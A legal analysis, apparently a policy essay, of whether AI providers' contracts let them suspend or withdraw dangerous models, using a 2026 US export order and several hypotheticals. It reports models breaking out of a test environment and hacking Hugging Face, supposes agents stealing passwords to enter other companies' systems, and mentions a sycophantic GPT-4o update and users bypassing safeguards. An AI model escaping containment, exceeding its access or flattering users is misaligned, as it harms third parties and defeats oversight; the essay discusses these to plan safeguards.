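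Anthropic seems to have met its duty to resume access as soon as reasonably possible after the cause of a suspension ends, at least for Fable 5. Mythos 5 is slightly less clear because, on June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about giving more Glasswing partners access, even though nobody needed a licence any longer. If any partner had to wait after that, it was because of an understanding with the government, not a legal prohibition. According to a July 1 update, access to both models was back.

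Anthropic also changed the model before restoring access, adding a filter that blocked the reported bypass but flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The suspension clause requires Anthropic to restore "the Services" but not to keep them unchanged, and a customer that disliked the filter had no option except to leave.

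### Whether the order prohibited service to American customers

The order applied to foreign nationals, but American customers lost the models too. Section I.3.a allowed Anthropic to suspend a customer if it reasonably believed that its "provision of the Services to Customer is prohibited by applicable law". It is unclear whether applicable law prohibited Anthropic from serving an American company.

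The government defined "foreign national" broadly. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the term covers anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident, as well as organisations not incorporated in the United States. Some shoppers using an American retailer's chat window would therefore be foreign nationals, even though the retailer would not.

Anthropic has a strong argument in the case of customers like this retailer. Section A.1 permits customers to use the services to power products for their own users, so serving the retailer includes serving its shoppers. Neither the retailer nor Anthropic knows the shoppers' nationalities. If the support desk had kept running on Fable 5, it would almost certainly have answered a foreign shopper within hours, which the order prohibited. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable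 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) likewise advised that such controls can apply to API calls from tools and automated systems as well as to people who log in directly.

Legion's position was similar. It was an American company, but part of its development team was Canadian, so Anthropic couldn't have kept serving the whole company without a licence.

The argument is weakest for a company whose use is entirely internal. Suppose an Ohio engineering firm employs only US citizens, and only they can use its account. The order didn't forbid Anthropic to serve them. Anthropic explained the shutdown by saying it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", which is a reason compliance was hard, not a claim that the law prohibited serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that companies might lose service even where their American staff "would not independently present the same access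 issue".

The firm could add that the contract gave Anthropic ways to distinguish it from other customers. Customers must cooperate with identity checks, and section M.8 forbids them to provide access to anyone where US law prohibits it. Anthropic could have asked the firm to certify that only citizens and lawful residents would use the model, and relied on that certification.

Anthropic would reply that a customer's promise is poor protection against criminal penalties. An employee might share the firm's API key with a contractor in Toronto, and Anthropic would have no way of noticing. It also had at most a few hours on a Friday evening to act, and could hardly have collected certificates from all its American customers by then. The clause requires only a reasonable belief about the law, and Anthropic could reasonably have feared that serving anyone it hadn't checked would break the order.

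The clause covers a belief that the law prohibits serving a customer, which is stronger than a fear that doing so might break the law. An arbitrator would probably overlook the difference on June 12, since few people would expect a company to risk violating a new and unexplained order. Google would have less trouble because its clause requires only a reasonable belief that the suspension was necessary to comply, and it could reasonably have believed that it had to suspend everyone. OpenAI would have to show that the law actually required it to cut off the firm, and the firm would answer that the law required it to cut off only foreigners.

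The Ohio firm's case would have improved as the days passed. By the second week, Anthropic had had time to set up some form of certification for customers with a small, known group of users, so the firm could argue that a belief that was reasonable on June 12 was no longer reasonable on June 24.

The limited return of Mythos 5 gives only limited support to the argument that Anthropic could serve selected customers. The June 26 letter also freed the named organisations' foreign employees from the licence requirement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The government had therefore removed the need to check nationality within those organisations, which Anthropic hadn't found a way to do.

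The suspension was probably valid for every customer at the start, and it probably remained valid throughout for most API customers, because most had staff or users whose nationality nobody had checked. A purely American customer with a closed group of users would have had a reasonable claim for the later days, but the claim would have been worth little unless Anthropic had promised to provide Fable 5. Few customers can have had time to negotiate such a promise, because Fable 5 was three days old.

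Published legal commentary has mostly dealt with the government's powers and offers little on whether a provider's right to suspend service on regulatory grounds covers customers outside the order. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) observes that most agreements with AI providers have broad provisions for such suspensions. It advises customers to find out what remedies they have but does not examine this question.

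### Cost and other grounds

Anthropic's right to suspend a customer that has become materially more expensive to serve could fill much of the gap. To serve American customers lawfully, Anthropic would have had to build a system to check the nationality of everyone who used the two models, including users of its customers' products. That would surely have been expensive, and the clause applies whatever the source of the extra cost.

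The ground fits the retailer better than the Ohio firm, because the clause refers to the cost of serving "Customer" and checking the Ohio firm's 40 passports is cheap. Anthropic would have to argue that the relevant cost was that of the whole system, since it couldn't sensibly build a process for one customer and refuse it to the rest. This seems a fair description of how a large online service works, but the clause refers to a single customer.

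A customer might also object that Anthropic never mentioned cost, but that shouldn't matter much, because the clause doesn't make a suspension depend on the reason Anthropic announces. Anthropic would still need evidence that it actually held a reasonable belief about the cost, and an estimate its lawyers produced a year later wouldn't be very convincing.

The other grounds are less useful. Anthropic could have obeyed the order without cutting off the Ohio firm, so the cutoff isn't easily justified by the "risk" to its services that the government might have punished the whole company for defiance. The supplier ground doesn't work for Bedrock, because in June Anthropic asked AWS to cut off the models.

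### European customers and American law

Customers in Europe and the UK contract with Anthropic Ireland under Irish law. They could ask whether a letter from the US Commerce Department is "applicable law" for an Irish company serving a UK customer.

The US order probably counts as applicable law even for customers who contract with the Irish subsidiary, because the suspension clause refers to applicable law in general, not just the law that governs the contract, and section M.8 expressly mentions American export restrictions. These customers also faced a greater practical obstacle. A company incorporated in Ireland is a foreign national under the American definition, so the US parent couldn't supply the models even to its own subsidiary without a licence. The order was also aimed at people like a British customer's own staff, which wasn't true for the Ohio firm.

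### The American power to order a withdrawal

The Commerce Department acted through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls. The bureau can notify a company by "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein notes that the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The department's action was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

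It is doubtful that the law allowed this. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The Harvard Law Review essay argues that Fable 5's users receive no technology in this sense, because they see the model's answers but never its weights or source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it stated in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't by itself count as a release.

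According to the essay, the government could also argue that a rival can extract the technology through ordinary use by distillation, which means training its own model on a large number of another model's answers. The rules give this argument little support, because programs in their finished, machine-readable form don't count as deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

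Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework plausible. He suggests that some answers might be controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. Banning all foreign access would then also require showing that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop those answers. He also notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

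Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. Four House members, two from each party, asked for the factual basis. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process the statute requires for emerging technologies.

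Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences (S&P Global, 2026). He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

These doubts have only a limited effect on the contracts. Anthropic's clause would protect it even if a court had struck down the order, because a company that receives a formal letter threatening prosecution can reasonably believe that the law prohibits what the letter forbids. Customers might have had an argument if no reasonable lawyer would have thought the order valid, but they would have had trouble making it because Rozenshtein called the authority plausible.

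### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act applies more directly to dangerous models. It lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

The Act calls this step a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that received such a request could easily show that the law required it to act. An arbitrator is unlikely to treat a demand backed by a fine of that size as optional, even if a customer pointed to the word "request".

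The procedure is better suited to a deliberate withdrawal than to an overnight one. Before requesting any action, the Commission can evaluate the model and open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

A European withdrawal would also apply only to the EU market, which would avoid the problem Anthropic faced in June, because providers know much more about where their customers are based than about each user's nationality. Anthropic and OpenAI already use separate companies for European contracts. If the Commission had a model withdrawn in Europe and the provider also switched it off in Ohio, the engineering firm could fairly say that no law had required the Ohio shutdown.

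### Orders, requests and commitments

A provider that obeys an order has much better protection under these contracts than one that agrees to an official's request. A request doesn't require or prohibit anything, so it doesn't satisfy any of the three suspension clauses. This is true even if the official hints that an order will follow, because Anthropic's clause applies only if serving the customer "is prohibited" at the time.

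According to Sacks, Anthropic received both the request and the letter within a day or so. It could have agreed to the request and withdrawn Fable 5 from customers on standard terms without breaking their contracts, because those terms did not promise them the model. But if it had guaranteed the model to a large customer, withdrawing it on request would have broken that contract, while withdrawing it after the letter probably would not have. A provider therefore has a contractual reason to ask for a written order, even when it is willing to cooperate. In June, that would have delayed the government by about a day, but an agency without a quick procedure might take months to issue an order.

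OpenAI agreed to a government request that month and released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). This was much easier under its contracts than a withdrawal would have been, because no customer lost existing access to the model.

These clauses don't cover a provider that withdraws a model because it has decided the model is too dangerous, unless a law already prohibits providing it. The force majeure clauses don't cover this either, because a company's own decision is within its control.

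The agreement that ended the June dispute created a situation between a government order and a request. DW reported that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. If Anthropic later withdrew a model to follow one of those protocols, it would be keeping a promise to the government, but the public accounts don't indicate that breaking the promise would itself be illegal. Customers could therefore argue that no law had prohibited the service.

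If Anthropic failed to keep its commitments and Commerce imposed the controls again, customers might blame Anthropic for the loss, but its suspension clause would still apply because the clause doesn't depend on who caused the prohibition. In the same position, OpenAI could also suspend service when the law required it, but it would struggle to claim force majeure for an order it could have avoided by keeping its promises.

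## Whether any clause permits an emergency withdrawal on safety grounds

None of the standard terms clearly lets a provider withdraw a generally available model from every customer because the model itself is dangerous. A provider would have to rely on a clause written for another purpose, or on never having promised the model in the first place. Five questions show how close each clause comes:

- Can the model's own danger be the reason, when no customer is at fault?
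- Can the provider apply the clause to all customers?
- Can it act without prior notice?
- Can the withdrawal last indefinitely?
- Do the terms expressly free the provider from liability for it?

A provider needs a single clause that passes all five tests. Anthropic's disclaimer for suspensions, for example, doesn't cover a withdrawal that isn't a valid suspension.

The table covers OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, Google Cloud's October 13, 2025 terms, Anthropic's undated terms, and the AWS and Microsoft terms described earlier. The row on Google's previews is based on Google's *Service Specific Terms* as they appeared online in July 2026. "Clear" means the clause's words cover the point on any sensible reading, "arguable" means they cover it on one reasonable reading, and "absent" means nothing in the clause supports it.

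| Clause | Model's own danger | All customers | No prior notice | Indefinite | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, suspension, 8.2(c) | Arguable | Arguable | Clear | Arguable | Absent |
| OpenAI, updates, 2.3 | Arguable | Clear | Clear | Clear | Absent |
| OpenAI, beta services, 12.3 | Arguable | Clear | Clear | Arguable | Clear |
| Anthropic, suspension, I.3 | Arguable | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
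| Google Cloud, suspension, 4.2(a) | Arguable | Arguable | Clear | Arguable | Absent |
| Google Cloud, discontinuation, 1.4 | Clear | Clear | Arguable | Clear | Absent |
| Google Cloud, previews, 5(b) of the service-specific terms | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Absent |
| AWS, discontinuation, 1.5 and 9.1 | Clear | Clear | Arguable | Clear | Clear |
| Microsoft, retirement, Product Terms | Clear | Clear | Arguable | Clear | Arguable |

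Google's preview clause comes closest to a recall right. Google may change, suspend or discontinue a preview "at any time without prior notice", and doesn't need a reason. It can still be liable, but only up to $25,000 or the ordinary cap, whichever is lower. OpenAI's beta clause limits liability further but mentions only changes, so it is arguable whether it covers withdrawal.

For generally available models, whether Anthropic's suspension clause permits an emergency withdrawal depends on one remaining question: whether a danger to the public counts as a "risk to" its services. If it does, the ground applies to every customer, because it doesn't depend on what any particular customer is doing. Anthropic has no row for retirement in the table because its terms contain no clause on the subject, and it probably doesn't need such a clause for customers to whom it hasn't promised a particular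 model.

Google, AWS and Microsoft can discontinue a model for almost any reason, including that it is dangerous, but in many cases they have promised a year's notice. To discontinue a dangerous model sooner in those cases, they need an exception to the notice requirement that covers the danger.

Google's suspension clause lets it suspend one customer to protect the others. Google could apply the same reasoning to each customer in turn until only one remained, when there would be no others left to protect. A court would probably ignore this problem and look at what Google believed when it made the decision, but the problem shows that the clause was not written for a general shutdown.

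All these answers assume that the customer has no signed promise of a particular model.

### Broad and narrow readings

Three phrases account for many of the "arguable" marks: Anthropic's "risk to" the services, Google's need to "protect the Services", and the "material security risk" that releases Google from its 12-month promise.

On a broad reading, these words cover any serious danger from a model. The contract defines none of the three. "Security" in ordinary English includes public security, and a government would certainly call a model that helps people make weapons a security risk. Google also didn't specify whose security has to be at risk, though it easily could have. The test in both suspension clauses is what the provider reasonably believes, so the provider doesn't have to be right about the danger.

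The broad reading also produces a more reasonable result. If "material security risk" excluded dangers to the public, a customer could insist on twelve months' notice before Google stopped serving a model that gives reliable help with biological weapons. Under California's Civil Code, courts should prefer an interpretation that makes a contract lawful and reasonable, and a customer would probably struggle to defend that delay as reasonable.

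Read narrowly, the phrases concern attacks, intrusions and customers' conduct. The neighbouring words support this reading. Anthropic pairs "risk to" with "attack on", and Google Cloud lists protection of the services alongside suspected unauthorised access and protection of its infrastructure.

Google's use of the same phrase elsewhere is stronger evidence. Under section 4(f) of its service-specific terms, Google may stop maintaining an old version of its premium software and require customers to upgrade "to address a material security risk". Upgrading fixes software vulnerabilities, so the phrase presumably refers to a vulnerability there. The exception to the 12-month promise was also already in Google Cloud's August 2020 terms, before Vertex AI existed. Google can't have had dangerous language models in mind when it wrote the exception, although general wording can cover things its drafters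 never imagined.

Google has also mentioned danger to people explicitly where it wanted a clause to cover it. Section 7.2 of the main terms excuses a party from warning the other about a legally required disclosure if the warning could lead to "death or serious physical harm to an individual". A customer could fairly ask why Google Cloud didn't use those words in section 1.4(e) or section 4.2.

The same argument applies to recall rights in general. Providers already write clauses that let them withdraw something when the customer is not at fault. The procedure for infringing products is one example. Another covers Google services that run on a rival's cloud. If the rival changes its services or terms and Google reasonably concludes that continuing is no longer commercially feasible, Google may suspend the affected service immediately, without its usual discontinuation obligations. Google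 could have written a similar clause for a dangerous model.

OpenAI's customers can make this argument most strongly, because OpenAI once had such a power in its Business Terms and removed it. The current agreement replaces earlier ones, so the old text is not itself binding. But California courts sometimes use outside evidence to interpret ambiguous words, and a customer that had accepted both versions would present the old one as evidence.

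Ambiguous wording may disadvantage OpenAI and Google more than Anthropic. When other methods of interpretation fail, California law usually interprets an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, but Anthropic's terms exclude that rule.

The two suspension clauses are better read narrowly. Whether "material security risk" should be read that way is less clear, and probably depends on the kind of danger. A model that finds and exploits flaws in other companies' software creates a security risk under almost any definition. Help with making a biological virus is a security risk in the sense that governments use, but less obviously in the sense that cloud engineers use. A model that encourages vulnerable people to harm themselves is also dangerous, but few people would call that a security risk. Google's contract therefore gives it the most freedom to withdraw a model over cyber dangers,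 and the least over some harms that ordinary users are more likely to encounter.

### A dangerous capability that nobody has misused

Suppose a provider continues testing a model after release and discovers that it gives reliable, step-by-step help with making a dangerous virus. The provider searches its records and finds no sign that anyone has asked for this help.

The suspension clauses are weakest in this case, because there has been no attack, intrusion or harmful use. The best clause for a developer is OpenAI's right to update its services under section 2.3, which doesn't require a reason. OpenAI could remove the model for everyone, email customers if the loss was material, and let them leave if they wanted to.

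OpenAI expects some updates to reduce functionality materially, since section 2.3 gives customers a right to leave when that happens. This weakens an objection a customer might raise, that an "update" normally means a newer version of something, not its disappearance. The government version of the agreement also helps OpenAI a little, because OpenAI promised those buyers a refund if it discontinued a service, which suggests it already believed it could.

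A customer with a signed order form that names the model would have the strongest objection. Because the order form takes precedence over section 2.3, OpenAI would have to rely on the Security Emergency clause, and its claim under that clause would be very weak if the customer used the model only to sort invoices.

Google may have an easier option than relying on its security exception. Section 1.4(e) doesn't require notice if Google replaces the lost function with a materially similar one, so Google could replace the model with a version of it that filters out questions about viruses. Most customers would barely notice, and they were never entitled to use the dangerous capability for harmful purposes.

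A vaccine laboratory might argue that the replacement wasn't materially similar for its purposes, because the filter could block its legitimate work. Google would also need to have the filter ready. If its engineers needed three weeks to build one, the model would be unavailable in the meantime, with no replacement, and Google would again have to argue that there was a "material security risk".

Customers who have reserved capacity for a model on Google's platform could also argue that Google can't end that capacity overnight, however dangerous the model is. Under section 20(o) of the service-specific terms, Google may discontinue its Provisioned Throughput feature for a model on at least six months' notice, or without notice if it provides a similar replacement. That rule applies despite the other provisions on discontinuation and has no security exception of its own.

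Google would answer that the suspension clause still applies because it doesn't concern discontinuing products. The question would again be whether cutting off the customer protects "the Services". Google also promises only commercially reasonable efforts to prioritise these customers' requests, and keeping a dangerous model running is hard to describe as commercially reasonable.

Anthropic can stop serving the model to customers on standard terms. If it had promised the model to a large customer, it would need to use its suspension clause, and the customer's best objection would be that a danger to the public doesn't count as a risk to the API under that clause. Anthropic could also end the contract with 30 days' notice, but that would be too slow if the danger were a virus.

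### Users who get past the safeguards

In the second case, the model has safeguards, but users have found a way around them. Someone posts a prompt online that makes the model answer questions it should refuse, and the provider sees it in traffic from hundreds of applications run by many different customers.

Of the customer-fault clauses, Anthropic's is the most useful for an emergency withdrawal on safety grounds, because it lets Anthropic suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer "or any User" is violating its usage rules.

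Section 3.3(h) of OpenAI's agreement addresses this behaviour more specifically by forbidding customers to bypass "safety mitigations" or permit their users to do so. If a customer argued that it had not permitted the bypass, OpenAI could then rely on the Security Emergency clause.

The strongest objection is that these clauses reach only the customers whose users are involved. How much that matters depends on the size of the customer's audience. Suppose the trick appears in one conversation out of every 10,000, at random:

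| Customer's conversations since the trick appeared | Chance that at least one used it |
|---|---|
| 500 | About 5% |
| 5,000 | About 39% |
| 50,000 | Over 99% |

Anthropic could reasonably believe, without checking, that a customer with 50,000 public conversations had a violating user, but it would need other evidence to reasonably believe this about a customer with 500. It would have even less basis for believing this about a company whose twelve accountants use the model for tax forms, since they have no reason to try the trick.

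So the provider could use these clauses to cut off most of the traffic but not most of the customers. That may be enough for safety if the remaining customers have small, known groups of users. But anyone could open a new account the next day and try the trick there, and the provider would have no violation to act on until they did. The provider would also have to close the model to new customers, which it can do without breaking any existing contract.

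Anthropic defines "Users" as the customer's own customers and end users. A violation by "any User" can therefore justify suspending only that customer, not every customer of Anthropic's services.

Customers would also say that the provider is blaming them for its own faulty safeguards. Google's terms give this complaint some support, because section 20(j) makes a customer responsible for how it uses or modifies safety filters, but the terms don't make customers responsible when a filter they haven't changed fails. Google also usually has to give a customer 24 hours to stop a user's violation. If hundreds of customers each blocked the offenders within a day, Google would have no ground for suspending those customers under section 4.1, even if new offenders arrived that evening.

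The provider can instead repair the safeguard, which is a modification and requires no suspension. The trick that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 was a problem that this kind of repair could address, though Anthropic withdrew that model because of a government order. When a repair takes days, the provider can close the worst-affected applications under the customer-fault clauses and add a crude filter for everyone else. It needs a full withdrawal only if no filter works well enough.

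### A model that does harm inside customers' systems

The third case involves an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with access to a customer's files and software. Suppose agents built on one model have begun to copy passwords and use them to enter other companies' systems. The customers asked for routine maintenance and did not know this was happening.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold after that. Work on products for customers continued. OpenAI therefore didn't need a contractual right to pause, because customers have no grounds to complain when a company stops its own training.

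If the same thing happened in customers' systems, OpenAI's Security Emergency clause would be the best one to use, because the danger would come from customers' ordinary use of the model and the clause's definition doesn't require misuse. Each customer running such an agent would be putting other companies at risk, so OpenAI could suspend them all without proving that any had broken a rule.

The clause still wouldn't apply to every customer. The retailer's support desk answers questions and can't enter anyone's systems, so suspending it would hardly be "necessary". To keep the suspension narrow, OpenAI might have to disable the model's tool use and leave ordinary conversation available, which may well be the right response anyway.

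The definition may also exclude harm that falls only on the customer. It ends with the words "liability to OpenAI, the Services, or a third party". If that list applies to all the earlier risks, it leaves out the customer, who is a party to the contract. An agent that deleted only the customer's own database would then not be causing a Security Emergency. OpenAI could reply that the list doesn't limit "security risk" and "credible risk of harm". It could also argue that the customer's staff and clients are third parties who would suffer from the loss.

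Google's suspension clause has the opposite problem. Section 4.2(a) protects other Google Cloud customers, so it is well suited to stopping agents that attack those customers, but poorly suited to stopping agents that attack anyone else or only the customer running them. Google might have a stronger basis in its right to suspend a customer for violating the acceptable use policy, since breaking into another company's systems would almost certainly be a violation.

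Google also makes customers "solely responsible" for the actions of agents they create or run within its agentic services. This makes it harder for a customer to blame the break-in on the model. But the same section gives customers their strongest objection to a general withdrawal, because it lets them decide whether an agent suits their purpose, what it may access and how closely to supervise it. A customer that runs the agent on an isolated network, with an engineer approving each step, could argue that the contract left these decisions to the customer, which made them carefully.

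Anthropic's clause applies if the agents attack Anthropic's own systems. If they attack other companies, Anthropic can probably argue that the customer or its users are violating the usage policy or the law. Customers would object that they didn't tell the model to break in. The clause depends on how the customer is "using the Services", and courts have barely begun to decide whether a person is using a service when it does something nobody asked for.

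### Withdrawing the model anyway

A practical lawyer might say that none of this matters much, because the provider can switch off a model that is dangerous enough and deal with the claims afterwards. Customers could usually recover only capped damages, excluding lost profits.

The example of the translation company, which lost $33,333 in undelivered service and $3 million in profit over ten days, supports this view. Suppose a provider withdraws a model from a thousand such companies, and each finds a substitute after ten days. Only ten have an order form that promises the model. If the standard terms permit the withdrawal for the other 990, the provider owes them no damages. It owes the remaining ten about $333,000 in total.

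The provider's cost rises to about $30 million if an arbitrator decides that a deliberate breach is "willful misconduct" under OpenAI's agreement, because the ten customers could then recover their lost profits. That is still a small price for preventing a serious catastrophe, and a provider that couldn't afford it probably shouldn't be running the model.

But the example depends on there being only ten signed commitments. If half the companies had such commitments, the same calculation would give about $17 million in direct losses, or $1.5 billion if lost profits were recoverable. The customers with the most to lose are also the most likely to have negotiated better remedies than the standard terms provide.

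A clear right to withdraw a model also reduces delay. An executive who has that right can use it immediately, whereas one who has to authorise a breach of contract will want legal advice first and may want the board's approval. The executive will also be tempted to wait for better evidence, because a false alarm would leave the company facing claims over an unnecessary withdrawal. A few days may not matter for a slow-moving problem, but they matter a great deal if people are already sharing a way to misuse the model.

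Lost trust would be harder to quantify. A bank that has a model switched off without warning may sensibly add a second provider, but it may also move to an open-weight model on its own servers, which nobody can withdraw. If many customers did that after one emergency withdrawal, the next would be less effective. Customers would surely also lose trust if they learned that a provider had kept a dangerous model running to honour its contracts. An emergency withdrawal clause that customers had read and planned for would limit the damage in both cases.

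### What the safety frameworks promise

The idea of agreeing on these powers with customers in advance dates back to at least 2023. That year, in *Deployment Corrections*, Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, proposed that AI developers prepare for dangers discovered after release as cybersecurity teams prepare for break-ins. The responses ranged from restricting particular users, through limiting how often people could use a model and what it could do, to a full shutdown. The paper recommended that developers keep control over access to their models and agree with downstream users that these responses are allowed.

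Developers have followed the first recommendation for their hosted models. The contracts cover the second unevenly, allowing restrictions on individual users in some detail but remaining vague about shutting down a whole model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a safety framework, a document that describes how the company tests for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. These frameworks deal mainly with decisions before release:

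- Anthropic made the most direct promise about released models in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version of May 2025, if a released model needed stronger safeguards than it had and interim measures couldn't control the risk, Anthropic would withdraw it and substitute a less capable model. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so customers shouldn't assume that this promise still applies.
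- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model with highly dangerous capabilities. This implies that a model shouldn't stay available if its safeguards turn out to be inadequate, but it falls short of a recall procedure.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its version of September 2025, requires a review of the safety case for a dangerous model before general release, and provides for further review afterwards.

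All three companies have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires a developer that finds a model's systemic risks unacceptable to take appropriate measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model where necessary. This commitment is broader than most of the companies' own wording, though the developer makes the first assessment of the risk.

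The customer terms don't mention the frameworks. OpenAI's agreement defines the policies it incorporates as the service-specific terms, the usage policies and the sharing and publication policy. The documents named in Anthropic's terms don't include the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google Cloud goes further and has both sides agree that neither relied on any statement outside the contract when entering into it.

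A provider's framework therefore gives it no contractual right to withdraw a model. Customers can't use the framework to demand a withdrawal either. Nor can the people a dangerous model might hurt, since both OpenAI's and Google's terms exclude claims by third parties. A framework could still be useful evidence, because a customer would find it much harder to prove bad faith or willful misconduct if the provider had published its criteria for withdrawing a model and then followed them.

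California law may give the frameworks more weight than the contracts do. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework required a model's withdrawal, the developer could argue that the law required it too. It could then use the suspension clause on legal requirements, which is much clearer than the one on security.

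The argument that the law compels withdrawal is promising but untested. It requires a framework that makes withdrawal mandatory, and most of the wording leaves the developer a choice. A customer would also point out that the Act lets developers revise their frameworks, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. It is hard to argue that the law compels a withdrawal if the developer can rewrite the requirement. Still, a developer that wanted a stronger right to withdraw models could partly secure one by writing a firm commitment into its framework, without renegotiating its contracts.

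### Voluntary withdrawals so far

Developers have withdrawn products over safety concerns without an order, but in the best-known cases business customers lost little.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that led the model to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

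OpenAI could roll back quickly because it had a good replacement, the version people had been using the week before. Contractually, the rollback was a modification, and few customers could have claimed that returning to a better-behaved model was a material loss of functionality. But if a dangerous capability appeared only in a new generation of models, going back would take away most of what customers had bought.

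Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, in November 2025, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Google said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for answering factual questions. The removal made consumers less likely to encounter the model, but developers could still use it through Google's API, and anyone with a copy of its open weights could keep running it.

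In an earlier and longer suspension, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people in February 2024, after the app had produced historically inaccurate images, and only began to restore the feature about six months later. Google could have correctly told customers in the first week that the pause was temporary, but a business that depended on the feature would have had to find another supplier long before it returned. A right to suspend a model therefore needs a time limit, or at least a rule for when a suspension becomes a retirement.

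### What an explicit clause would have to say

A clause along these lines would pass the five tests without leaving the customer to bear the whole cost:

> If Provider reasonably believes that a Model creates a serious risk of harm to any person, Provider may suspend or withdraw that Model for all customers, whether or not Customer or its users have breached this Agreement. Provider will give as much notice as the risk allows, which may be none, and will explain its reasons in writing within ten days. If Provider does not restore the Model within 60 days, it will treat the Model as retired. Provider will refund prepaid fees for the Model and reduce any minimum commitment in proportion to Customer's past use of it. Unless it acted in bad faith, Provider will have no other liability for the withdrawal. This clause applies despite any Order Form, service-level commitment or notice period.

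The hardest words to agree on would be "serious risk of harm". A provider would want them as loose as possible, while a customer would worry that a provider short of chips could use safety as a pretext to withdraw its most expensive old model. Requiring test results or incident reports from before the decision would make this harder. So would a ban on selling the withdrawn model to anyone else, but the provider may have a good reason to keep it available to a few security researchers. The clause could allow such exceptions if the provider disclosed them.

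The payment terms have a precedent in Google's warranty for premium software. If that software doesn't work as documented and a repair or replacement isn't commercially reasonable, the customer has to stop using it. Google then refunds or credits any prepaid amounts and releases the customer from its commitment to pay for future use. A customer who loses access to a model because it is dangerous has at least as good a claim to be released. Without these payment terms, customers would have to pay for the provider's mistake in releasing the model, and large customers would probably refuse to sign.

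The clause also has to be in the right document. Order forms take precedence in OpenAI's contracts, so the clause would need to override them expressly and appear in each new one. Google Cloud puts its data processing addendum first, then order forms, then the main agreement, and most of the linked documents last. The 12-month promise in Google's main agreement could therefore override a recall right placed only in the service-specific terms, even if that right began with "notwithstanding".

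The definition of "Model" would have to cover fine-tuned versions, reserved capacity and any private arrangement to keep an old model running. Otherwise the provider might withdraw the model from small developers while its largest customers kept using it.

Finally, the developer would need matching clauses in its contracts with the cloud companies. Each contract should require the cloud company to remove a model within a fixed number of hours of the developer's request and leave any argument about the evidence until later. The cloud company's own customer terms should then accept that request as a sufficient reason for removal. AWS's emergency exception already provides most of what its terms would need. OpenAI would also have to make sure that its clause with Microsoft covered models Microsoft can run under its own licence.
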